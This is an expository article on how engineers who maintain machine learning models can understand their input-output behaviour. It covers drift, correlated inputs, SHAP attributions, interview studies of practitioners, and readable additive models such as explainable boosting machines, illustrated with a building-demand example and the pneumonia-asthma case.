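# Explaining a model's input-output behaviour to the engineers who maintain it

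## What it means to explain a model's behaviour to the people who maintain it

A machine learning model is a function that takes a set of input values and returns an output, such as a forecast, a score or a label. Programmers write the code that trains the model, but nobody writes the function itself. A training algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs come close to the recorded answers in a set of past examples. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) separates the model in this sense from the system around it, which includes the data pipelines, the serving software, the applications that use the outputs and the people who run them.

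Explaining a model's input-output behaviour means describing how its output changes as its inputs change. A loan applicant may want this description for a single decision, but the engineers who maintain the model want it for the whole range of inputs the model may receive, because they cannot know in advance where the next fault will appear.

One example is a model that predicts an office building's electricity demand for each hour of the day. Its four inputs, or features, are the hour, the number of people in the building, and the readings of two outdoor temperature sensors, A and B, which normally agree. Its training data cover two years of past hours, each with its metered demand.

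### Why a learned function is hard to maintain

Suppose the forecasts run too high in the evening. If a programmer had written the forecasting rule by hand, an engineer could find, read and change the line that deals with evenings, but the trained model has no such line. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, railway and car industries, explains that data determine the behaviour of a machine learning component, while instructions determine that of a classical algorithm. People designed the steps of the training and can more or less follow them, but the resulting function does not rest on anyone's analysis of buildings and electricity.

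An engineer also can't easily change one part of the function and leave the rest alone. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. If the values of one input shift, or if an engineer adds or drops an input, the weight of every other input may change when the model is next trained. Adding a humidity reading to the building model could change how its forecasts depend on occupancy, even though nothing about occupancy has changed.

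Faults in a machine learning system can also be hard to notice. Faults in ordinary software often show up as crashes or error messages. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, and in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* they describe these systems as failing silently, through wrong decisions. The software keeps running and its responses remain technically valid while their quality declines. A forecast of 420 kilowatts looks equally plausible whether the building goes on to draw 420 or 300.

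### Who the maintainers are and what they do

A maintainer is an engineer or data scientist responsible for keeping a trained model working. Job titles vary. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 people it calls machine learning engineers, and distinguishes them from typical data scientists by their deployment and maintenance duties. *How to explain it to data scientists?* (Degen, Min and Nagaraja, 2025) assigns the same duties to data scientists. Some of the companies in Shankar and colleagues' interviews run on-call rotations of one or two weeks, during which one engineer is responsible for a given model and opens a ticket for each incident.

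Much of the work is diagnosis, which means tracing a symptom, such as a user complaint or a sudden shift in the model's outputs, back to its cause. This can be slow. A participant in one of Leest and colleagues' focus groups described two busy weeks spent on a rise in false alarms, which the team traced to a changed setting in how source data entered the pipeline.

Maintainers also check updates. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed commonly release a new version in stages to a growing share of users, and review the results before each stage. A lower average error is weak reassurance, since a new building model could still be less accurate than the old one on hot evenings. Several of these engineers therefore keep separate evaluation data for groups of inputs that have caused trouble. A maintainer can also write a behavioural test, a set of inputs with a stated expectation about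 the outputs. For the building, one test might raise both temperature readings from 25 to 30 degrees at two in the afternoon, hold everything else fixed, and require that the forecast does not fall.

Maintainers also regularly have to decide whether to retrain, that is, to fit the model again on newer data. Many teams use a fixed schedule or a fixed threshold on some measure of change in the data, which *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes as simple but brittle. Many harmless changes can cross a threshold, and without recorded correct answers it is hard to tell them from harmful ones, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025). Instead of retraining, a maintainer can return to an earlier version, restrict what the system does, or patch the output with a hand-written rule. One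 engineer in the study by Shankar and colleagues had a model that kept missing the name of the Egyptian president because writers spell it in so many ways. Retraining would have meant relabelling the training data, so the engineer added a rule that matches similar spellings.

### Telling a data fault from a model fault

Before choosing any of these remedies, a maintainer has to work out whether the fault lies in the model or in the data reaching it. Leest and colleagues found that data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure, coming up in six of their seven sessions.

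Some notation helps to keep the cases apart. Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct output. Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in how the inputs relate to the correct output. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, set out the main forms:

- In covariate drift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation P(Y | X) stays fixed. A summer hotter than any in the training data would be a case.
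- In concept drift, P(Y | X) itself changes. If the owner installs more efficient cooling, the same heat and the same crowd draw less power than before.
- In data corruption, a fault upstream alters the recorded inputs, but the relation that the model should capture has not moved. Sensor B sticks at 35 degrees, say.

A monitor that tracks only the error rate may not distinguish new cooling equipment from a stuck sensor. The new equipment is a reason to retrain the model, but retraining on data from the stuck sensor would fit the model to false readings, which Sadeghian and colleagues class as an error rather than a repair.

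They built an automatic policy that chooses among retraining, alerting a person and rolling back to the previous version, and compared it with simpler policies on 13 data streams. When the cost of retraining was low, policies that retrained often did better. At higher costs, the automatic policy individually beat periodic retraining, retraining on every detected change and doing nothing, but it beat all three at once on only four streams, and only within a limited range of costs. This suggests that maintainers cannot simply leave the choice to a detector. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that, in practice, tools largely automate the detection of problems, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people.

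### Inputs that move together

The two temperature sensors, A and B, are correlated, which means their readings tend to move together. This causes a problem for nearly every method of explanation. Because the sensors have almost always agreed, the training data contain hardly any information about how much of the temperature effect belongs to each. Suppose demand rises by 4 kilowatts per degree. Three versions of the model, P, Q and R, could fit the past data equally well.

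| Version | Temperature part of the forecast (kW) | Both sensors rise by 1 degree | Sensor B alone reads 10 degrees too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 × A | +4 kW | no change |
| Q | 2 × A + 2 × B | +4 kW | +20 kW |
| R | 6 × A − 2 × B | +4 kW | −20 kW |

No accuracy test on the old data can separate these versions, but their forecasts will differ when sensor B fails. A maintainer who knows that version R is running can then recognise a forecast 20 kilowatts too low as a possible sign of a sensor reading too high. Without that knowledge, the low forecast would suggest a sensor reading too low. Sculley and colleagues warn that many learning methods credit two correlated inputs equally, or pick the less directly causal one, and that the model becomes brittle if the correlation later changes.

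Correcting a faulty input can also make a model's forecasts worse. Sculley and colleagues give the case of an input that was miscalibrated when the model was trained. If both sensors had read three degrees too high for the whole two years, the fitted parameters would already compensate for the error, and the forecasts would be fine. When a technician recalibrated the sensors, the readings would become correct, but the forecasts from all three versions would drop by 12 kilowatts overnight because the parameters would still be compensating for the old error.

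### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, such as its forecast of 420 kilowatts for three o'clock last Tuesday. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over many inputs. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter last updated in 2024, draws the same distinction between explaining a prediction and explaining a model. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach observe in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that most techniques applied to a finished complex model yield local explanations.

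A local explanation usually consists of attributions, which are numbers measuring how much each input contributed to one output. The best-known kind, SHAP values, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose the building model's two sensors are merged into a single temperature, so that it has three inputs, and its average forecast is 300 kilowatts. The sum for last Tuesday at three might be 300 + 40 (hour) + 50 (occupancy) + 30 (temperature) = 420. The method starts from the average and brings in the actual input values one at a time, in every possible order, recording how much the forecast changes at each step. An input's SHAP value is the average of the changes it produces. In this example, the hour adds 40 whenever it comes in. Occupancy adds 30 if it comes in before temperature and 70 if it comes in after, which averages to 50. Temperature adds 10 before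 occupancy and 50 after, which averages to 30. The sum is exact, but 40 of the 120 kilowatts above the average arise only because the building was both hot and full, and an engineer can't tell this from the three numbers because the method splits those 40 kilowatts evenly between occupancy and temperature.

The attributions for a single forecast don't show what the forecast would be at 35 degrees, or at midnight. An engineer can compute attributions for thousands of hours and plot them together, which gives a kind of global explanation, but the plot still lacks whatever the individual attributions leave out. Delseny and colleagues hold that the people who develop a model need precise and complete information about how its outputs relate to its inputs, while ordinary users need much less detail. Maintainers seem to need the same information as developers, because they take over the model and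 face the same problem.

### Behaviour, mechanism and correctness

A model's behaviour is what an engineer can establish by supplying inputs and recording outputs. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes algorithm auditing as feeding in new inputs and reviewing the results, without needing to know the algorithm's design. A model's mechanism is the internal computation that turns inputs into outputs. Two models with quite different mechanisms can behave identically, and the difference would not matter for deciding whether the evening forecasts are safe to use. Knowing the mechanism may still help an engineer understand why a behaviour arose.

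An accurate explanation of a model's behaviour also doesn't establish whether that behaviour is right. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained models to predict the risk of death from pneumonia. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk. The rule matched the hospital records because patients with asthma went straight to intensive care and did well there. But it was dangerous as a guide to who could safely stay at home. Although the rule was easy to read, recognising it as a fault required knowledge of how hospitals treat patients with asthma.

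### What a global account can convey

The simplest thing to report is the direction of an input's effect, for instance that the forecast rises with occupancy. Next is the size of the effect, such as half a kilowatt per person. A common measure called feature importance gives a rough idea of size but not direction. The engineer computes it, as *Explainability* describes, by shuffling one input's values among the records and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

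The shape of an input's effect often matters more than its direction or size. In a building with electric heating, demand is high in cold weather, low in mild weather and high again in hot weather, so a single average slope for outdoor temperature could be near zero even though temperature is the input that matters most. An effect curve, which plots the model's average output (or average change in output) against the value of one input, would show the dip in mild weather.

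Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Five extra degrees may add a lot to the model's output at two in the afternoon and nothing at three in the morning, when the cooling is off. Interactions are the main reason global explanation is hard. Without them, the model would be a sum of separate functions, one per input, and a curve for each would describe it completely. Models that engineers build this way on purpose are called additive models, and the separate functions are called shape functions. Some additive models also include a few functions of two inputs. A model with many interactions has no such short and complete description, so any brief account of it loses some fidelity, or closeness to what the model does.

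An engineer can study direction, size, shape and interactions without knowing the correct answers, because they are all properties of the function. To find the regions where the model fails, the engineer also needs the meter readings. The result is usually a list of slices, which are groups of inputs that share a condition, such as all hours above 32 degrees with the building nearly empty.

There are five competing views on how to give maintainers a global account of a model's behaviour: use a model whose behaviour people can read directly, plot the effect of each input, train a simpler model (a surrogate) to imitate it, report the slices of data on which it fails, or describe its behaviour in words and answer questions about it. The disagreement is mostly about the evidence on whether engineers read the explanations correctly, whether explanations help them find and repair faults, and whether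 explanations stay useful after the data and the model change.

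## What maintainers say they need from explanations

Most of what researchers know about maintainers' needs comes from interviews. Since about 2019, several teams have asked engineers and data scientists how they maintain trained models, what goes wrong, and what they would like to know when it does. Their answers are good evidence of where the work is difficult but weaker evidence of which explanations would help, because none of these studies involved watching a maintainer use an explanation to diagnose a real fault.

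### Who uses explanations, and which kind

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About thirty of the interviewees described how their organisations already used explanations. Most of the explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to check what a model had learned before releasing it. Few reached the people affected by the model's decisions. The usual explanation was a set of attributions for a single output, most often Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation, though some had studied them in research.

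One company in these interviews detects drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers could use heatmaps, which mark the parts of a frame that most affected the output, to work out why the model had wrongly detected a smile in one video. They could not do the same for 100 million frames, because averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel gives nothing meaningful.

The other twenty or so interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools. Many of their requests concerned the model's overall behaviour, whereas the tools in use explained individual predictions. They wanted to find the regions of the input space where a model did worse than average and to know how to divide credit among correlated inputs. One wondered whether five inputs might do as well as sixty. However, Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led these interviews and asked,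 among other things, whether explainability would help.

More recent interviews suggest that many teams don't use even local tools. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. No organisation explicitly reported using explainability algorithms on its recommender system, the software that chooses which articles to show. Engineers mostly debugged by hand, for example by picking a few users and checking what the model recommended to them. One product owner guessed that the engineers "probably use everything", so some use may have gone unreported.

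Who the maintainers will be is also unsettled. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders develop, test and integrate the model. Breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, know the subject or the law and look for faults. Consumers use the outputs. Maintainers are mostly builders, although one person can hold several roles.

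*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports on 36 interviews centred on manufacturing. Some interviewees expected service technicians or machine operators to monitor and maintain models, while others thought only data scientists could. A technician without training in machine learning would presumably not need the same explanation as a data scientist who can already read an effect curve.

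### Finding the cause of a fault

Practitioners in several studies wanted help locating a fault before they wanted detail about the model. One data scientist told Hong and colleagues about a problem that could have come from either the model or the engineering around it, and said the gruelling part was "figuring out which side has the problem". A data engineer at a bank said there was so much data that just seeing the results of such an investigation could take several days.

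Eight of the 15 people whom Kareem and colleagues interviewed named data, back-end systems or infrastructure as a main difficulty. This fits what Leest and colleagues heard in their focus groups. An explanation of the model's behaviour can partly help with such faults. It can point an engineer to sensor B, as with version R of the building model, but it will not show that a technician replaced the sensor on Tuesday.

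A global account would be most directly useful for dealing with drift. One organisation told Bhatt and colleagues that it could measure how far each input had drifted, but wanted to cross-reference this with the inputs that affect the model a lot. If occupancy hardly changes the building forecast but temperature changes it a lot, a large drift in occupancy can probably wait, while a smaller drift in temperature might need attention the same day.

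For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners, each at a different company. A data scientist who works on recommendations said that drift metrics sometimes react too late and sometimes flag drift that the model is not sensitive to. A single importance score for each input would only partly solve this, because an input can matter little on average but a great deal in the range it is drifting into. Temperature, for example, might matter little during a mild year but much more if the year ended in a heatwave.

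Many teams bypass drift detection by retraining on a schedule or whenever enough new data has arrived. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees retrains a detector of forged documents after finding 50 new high-quality forgeries. In a follow-up survey of 50 practitioners, the statement that teams often do this scored 4.00 out of 5 for agreement. A team that retrains every week regardless has less use for an explanation of drift, at least until retraining fails to fix a problem. One respondent cautioned that new data does not necessarily produce a better model.

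### Choosing a repair

Two studies by Siemens researchers, led by Helmut Degen, focus on what happens after someone notices a fault. In *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?* (2023), Degen, Budnik and colleagues studied what they call the model manager, who monitors several AI systems that check product quality in factories. Ten participants went through a mock-up of an incident in which a model's F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed defects and false alarms, had dropped from 61% to 37%.

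The mock-up showed this drop on a timeline with a change of soldering paste, presented as a likely cause. It then listed an immediate action to limit the damage, followed by longer-term repairs, with the expected time and return for each. A last screen showed whether the chosen repair had worked. The researchers concluded that model managers need information from the factory as well as about the AI, and that a good explanation should enable its reader to act. The participants mostly saw a record of events, measurements and proposed actions, with little about how the model's outputs depend on its inputs.

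Degen and colleagues then recruited 12 data scientists at Siemens, who had 3 to 36 years of industrial experience. Seven of them had maintained models. The research team, made up of a specialist in human-centred AI and two data scientists, first drew a diagram of the information they thought a data scientist would need. In interviews between August and December 2024, they asked each participant what was missing from the diagram, what was unnecessary and what should be moved.

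One participant wanted to see recurring patterns, such as a score that falls on a particular machine every Monday from six to nine in the morning. Another wanted the expected downtime and the cost of doing nothing. The team revised the diagram and took it back to the same 12 people in January 2025. The participants chose the items that would help with each of five purposes: understanding the reason for an outcome, comparing outcomes, judging accuracy, predicting effectiveness, and trusting the outcome. The seven items on the list for maintaining a model received 153 selections in all.

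| Item | What it contains | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The task, operating conditions, constraints and objectives | 7 |
| Reported symptom | Which measurements changed, where and when, and what else changed around them | 17 |
| Ranked causal factors | Likely causes, with confidence levels and past cases | 19 |
| Historical evidence for each action | Past cases that bear on a proposed repair | 32 |
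| Simulated evidence for each action | Results of trying the repair in a simulated production environment | 30 |
| Ranked responsive actions | Proposed repairs, with confidence levels, time, return and affected components | 41 |
| Causal chain | Context, symptom, causes, actions and projected results, in that order | 7 |

Each item could receive at most 60 selections, one from each person for each purpose. The ranked actions received the most, 41, and 11 of the 12 participants chose them for predicting how effective an outcome would be. The three items about actions received two thirds of all selections. The participants also ranked the purposes, with 1 as the most important. "Reason" had the best mean rank, 2.2, though one participant disagreed, saying "I don't care why it works if it works". Prediction followed at 2.8, comparison and trust at 2.9, and accuracy at 3.2.

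The researchers asked participants to imagine a future system that does most of the maintenance and proposes repairs for a data scientist to approve. An "outcome" in the maintenance task is therefore one of that system's proposals. Understanding the reason for it means understanding why the system recommends retraining, for example, not why the building model forecasts 420 kilowatts. Ranked actions may have been popular partly because the imagined job was to select an action.

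### Input/output relationships and causal stories

Degen and colleagues list an "input/output relationship" among the kinds of content that data scientists requested. They use the term to mean knowing which inputs to change to get a certain outcome. This is narrower than an account of how the output varies over the whole range of inputs, and it starts from the desired result. For the building, someone might ask what would lower the forecast from 420 to 400 kilowatts. If each person adds half a kilowatt, one answer is 40 fewer people. An effect curve for occupancy could supply that answer, but a collection of such answers would not give the whole curve.

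Even this narrower request may use "inputs" in an unusual sense. In the study's diagrams, inputs include the objectives and constraints that a data scientist enters into the imagined system, and one participant wanted to adjust these after seeing interim results. None of the seven maintenance items focuses on the relationship between inputs and outputs. The study shows that data scientists want to steer outcomes, but it gives little indication of whether they want a full description of the input-output function.

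Degen and colleagues recommend presenting everything as a causal story that runs from context to symptom to cause to repair, with the details underneath. But the causal chain, the item that does this, received only 7 of the 153 selections, tied with the inputs for the fewest. Only one participant chose it for understanding the reason for an outcome, the purpose it seems best suited to.

The counts and the advice can be reconciled. The causal chain mostly repeats what the other items contain, so a participant looking for useful content might pass over it and still want the other items in causal order. One participant did complain in the second round that causal connections were missing. But this explanation is a guess about participants' motives, and the counts themselves don't support the advice. A better test would be to give two groups the same material, one in causal order and the other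 in no particular order, and compare their diagnoses.

The researchers acknowledge that a causal story can also mislead, because neighbouring items in it may have no causal connection, so the data scientist has to check. If the soldering paste happened to change on the day a camera slipped out of focus, an engineer following the timeline could look in the wrong part of the factory.

The study has other limits. Participants in the second round judged a list they had helped to write, which the researchers say probably biased the answers. All 12 worked for the same company and came from the researchers' personal network, and five had never maintained a model. Eleven agreed or strongly agreed that the content would help a data scientist choose a repair with confidence, but nobody chose one for a real fault.

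Decker and colleagues nevertheless found similar wishes in their wider sample. Their interviewees wanted explanations to indicate an error's type and urgency, recommended actions, and what would happen if nobody acted. They also wanted to know which inputs matter and how to adjust the model, which are closer to questions about its behaviour. This agreement is only partly independent, because many interviewees worked for Siemens and the interviewers began with hypotheses, such as that explainability supports monitoring.

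### Comparing versions and consulting experts

Model builders told Hong and colleagues that they rarely study one model in isolation. They compare several, including old versions with new ones, and generally keep the data the same so that any difference comes from the model. They had no established method for this and few suitable tools. A comparison on the same data can also miss differences. It would not distinguish versions P, Q and R of the building model unless the data included hours when the two sensors disagree.

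Builders also need to compare a model with what experts believe. One head of machine learning in the same interviews turned these beliefs into constraints on the model, for example that a higher school grade must never lower a score. She wanted better tools for finding out why a model violates such expectations. Another participant warned that some of a client's firmest beliefs turn out to be "superstition", so when the model and the client disagree, either could be wrong. A third wanted to explore how a model would behave in different scenarios.

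Financial institutions told Bhatt and colleagues that they want a related check on the shape of the function. They want to make small changes to the inputs and see how far the outputs move, because an unexpectedly large jump can be a sign of an unstable model.

In news organisations the experts are editors. Three of the nine organisations that Kareem and colleagues studied have internal dashboards that show editors what the recommender is doing. At one organisation, the recommender had linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The software was built to detect similar content, and the two articles were similar, but the editors thought the pairing might be inappropriate. An engineer looking only at accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

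An explanation also has to be reliable enough to show to someone else. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME, a method that explains one output by fitting a simple model around it, gave very different results from run to run. The data scientist found SHAP more consistent, but was not sure that was good enough. Decker and colleagues heard similar doubts about whether explanation methods work on complex models. The data scientists in that study found explanations useful for seeing whether a model had captured meaningful relationships, but often not for deciding whether it was ready to deploy.

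### Needs that depend on the field

Regulation causes the sharpest differences between fields. In Wang and colleagues' interviews, two practitioners who work on financial fraud gave explainability the highest possible rating, because a bank that freezes a transaction must be able to justify the freeze to regulators. The ratings from all 15 interviewees ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. In healthcare, a senior data scientist told Hong and colleagues that doctors had named five things they always look at, and that a ranking of 200 inputs would be no use to them. That is a consumer's need, however, and the maintainer of the same model might have to look at the other 195 inputs.

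News engineers had less use for explanations, partly because they had more pressing work. One described a data science team of four generalists with no specialist in the subject. But a data scientist who builds recommendation systems for a company of more than 10,000 people told Wang and colleagues about collecting bad cases, such as plainly irrelevant search results, and using explanation tools to find the causes. Staff and time may affect how useful engineers find explanations as much as the type of model does.

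Practitioners look more united in the follow-up survey. The statement that explainability helps with maintenance and builds users' trust scored 4.18 out of 5, but it combines two claims, so a respondent who cared only about trust could agree with it. All eight of the survey's main findings scored between 3.98 and 4.24, which suggests that respondents were inclined to agree with any statement they read.

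### The needs, task by task

The table below groups the requests by task. The last column lists what a global account of the model's behaviour could contribute. These entries are inferences from the requests, and the studies did not test them.

| Task | What practitioners want to know | Where the request appears | What a global account could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a drift alarm | Whether the drifting inputs affect the outputs much | Bhatt and colleagues | The size of each input's effect, including in the range it is moving into |
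| Trace a fault | Whether it lies in the data, the software or the model, and what changed | Hong and colleagues; Degen and colleagues | How the outputs would respond to a suspected bad input |
| Find weak spots | Where the model does worse than average, and why | Bhatt and colleagues | Slices with high error, where correct answers are available |
| Approve a new version | How it differs from the old one | Hong and colleagues | Two descriptions to compare, including for unusual inputs |
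| Check against expert knowledge | Whether effects have the expected direction, without sudden jumps | Hong and colleagues; Bhatt and colleagues | The direction and shape of each effect, and the main interactions |
| Choose a repair | The options, with evidence, costs and likely results | Degen and colleagues; Decker and colleagues | Which relationship needs to change, but nothing about costs or past repairs |
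| Confirm a repair | Whether the symptom has gone | *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?* | Whether the faulty relationship has changed |
| Answer an auditor | Why the model made a decision, and whether it is sound | Wang and colleagues; Bhatt and colleagues | The general pattern, alongside a local explanation of the decision |

Maintainers asked for all of these things, but the studies' closest evidence that explanations help is practitioners' accounts of their own work. At the company that analyses drivers' faces, for example, explanations revealed that a detector for raised cheeks depended on the mouth instead, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. This fault was worth finding, but nobody recorded how often such explanations had pointed to the wrong cause, or whether the engineers would have found the fault anyway. The news engineers already check a handful of users by hand,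 so a fair test of an explanation would compare it with those checks rather than with no help.

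## The case for models whose behaviour can be read directly

Maintainers want to know the direction and shape of each input's effect, which is hard to extract from a complex model and easy to see in a simple one. Some researchers conclude that engineers should train a readable model from the start. The best-known argument for this is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

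An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the second model matched the first everywhere, engineers could use it instead of the black box. So as long as they need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and engineers don't know which inputs those are. When something fails, they also have two models to troubleshoot. A readable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the model.

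An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that it may not, because age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can use race in their place. Similarly, a stand-in that reads only sensor B could match version P of the building model, which reads only sensor A, until one of the sensors failed.

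In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained a readable model to identify past heart attacks from answers to a US health survey. They then applied explanation tools to it as if it were a black box and compared the results with the model's actual behaviour. LIME's ten most important inputs included only about six of the true ten, and a larger sample did not help. A version of SHAP did better. Its ranking correlated with the true one at 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of importance, but an engineer who relied on LIME's list would still have looked at several wrong inputs.

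### How an additive model learns its curves

Rudin often favours very short models, such as three rules about age, sex and past offences that predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and his co-authors prefer additive models, which can be much larger. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write the version with pairs of inputs as

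g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the expected output, b is a constant, each f_i is the shape function of one input, and each f_ij is a function of two inputs, which an engineer can view as a heat map. The link function g sets the scale on which the parts add up. It leaves a forecast in kilowatts unchanged but converts a probability to log-odds, so adding 1 to the sum multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

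The most widely discussed model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation as part of an open-source package from Microsoft. It learns in these steps:

1. The algorithm divides each input's range into narrow bins and starts with every shape function flat at zero.
2. It picks one input, say the hour, and fits a tiny decision tree to the model's current errors. By default the tree asks a single question, such as whether it is later than eight in the morning, and has one correction for each answer. The algorithm adds only 4% of that correction to the model.
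3. It does the same for occupancy, using the errors that remain, then for temperature, and then returns to the hour. It can go round thousands of times, and stops when the forecasts for held-back records no longer improve.
4. Because each tree uses only one input, the algorithm can add up all the trees for that input into a single stepped curve. This is the shape function.
5. It then freezes these curves and looks at the errors they leave. As Caruana (2020) describes in a tutorial, a method called FAST ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how well they match those errors. The algorithm trains functions for the best pairs in the same gradual way.

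By default, the package repeats the training on 16 samples of the data and averages the results. The spread among the 16 gives each curve its error bars. According to InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the default algorithm has, since February 2024, mixed the strict rotation with greedy steps, which go to whichever input is expected to bring the largest improvement. This can raise accuracy, but it can also change the curves.

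### Reading a forecast and spotting a data fault

To make a forecast, the model looks up one number on each curve and adds them, as InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* explains. Take a smaller office building, with a base of 40 kilowatts and a single temperature input. At three on a warm, busy afternoon, the hour adds 12, occupancy adds 9 and temperature adds 15:

40 + 12 + 9 + 15 = 76 kW

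This looks like a list of SHAP values, but the engineer can do more with it. If the temperature curve is −5 at 20 degrees, the forecast for the same hour on a cooler, 20-degree day drops by 20 kilowatts to 56, and the drop is the same at any hour and any occupancy. If the model also had a function for occupancy and temperature together, their joint effect would appear as a separate item in the sum, whereas SHAP would split it between the two inputs.

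Now suppose the temperature curve reads −10 at one degree below zero and −10 at one degree above, but +6 at exactly zero. Nothing about a building explains a jump of 16 kilowatts at a single temperature. The data logger probably writes 0 when the sensor drops out, and the sensor mostly drops out on hot afternoons, so the model has learned to treat a reading of zero as a hot afternoon. Its accuracy on past data may look fine, since it forecasts those afternoons fairly well, but on a morning when the temperature really is zero, the forecast will be 16 kilowatts too high.

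The curve also helps the engineer avoid a bad repair. Flattening the spike would correct the forecasts for freezing mornings but make them too low whenever the sensor dropped out. It would be better to record missing readings as missing and retrain, because an EBM can learn a separate contribution for missing values.

Caruana and colleagues found a real case of this in hospital data. Their model's curve for heart rate was high at very low and very high rates and oddly flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the data used 0 for any rate that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal. These zeros accounted for 91% of patients. If a hospital using this model began to record normal heart rates as measured, most patients would move into a range where the model had no training data.

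### The pneumonia model

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models in the 1990s project that produced the asthma rule. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

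The neural networks were more accurate than the rule-based model, but the researchers reasoned that the networks had surely learned the same asthma pattern from the same records. They knew how to correct for asthma, for instance by removing that input and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could change by hand.

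Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, using 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs. The function for asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the functions for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had been right to worry about problems other than asthma, but had not noticed these two. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, explains that the team missed the chest pain problem because the old rule-based system had not learned a rule about it.

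Caruana and colleagues offer two ways to repair the model's asthma function. An engineer can delete it, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not push risk scores up or down overall, because training centres each function so that its average contribution is zero. But deletion gives patients with asthma an average risk, and their true risk without intensive care is probably higher. Engineers can't estimate how much higher from the records, because these patients usually got that care. The researchers could see from the curve where to intervene, but they needed medical knowledge to choose the new value.

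Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model is unsafe for treatment decisions but suits a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths given the care that patients actually receive.

### Editing the curves by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing shape functions on screen. The user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, set it to zero, or make it rise or fall steadily with as little change as possible. After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for all records or for a chosen group, and shows which other inputs are unusual among the affected records. It also keeps a log of edits that the user can annotate and undo.

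A physician on the team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The model's risk curve for temperature had a peak at 96°F, but there is no physiological reason for 96 to be riskier than 95, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked before treating these children for sepsis. They flattened the dip because they feared a low score would make a sick child look healthy.

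Overall accuracy is a poor check for bad edits. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, and the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy dropped by only 0.0004. An unjustified edit to the same part of the curve could have changed accuracy just as little. Wang, Kale and colleagues accept that their safeguards can't rule out biased or malicious edits.

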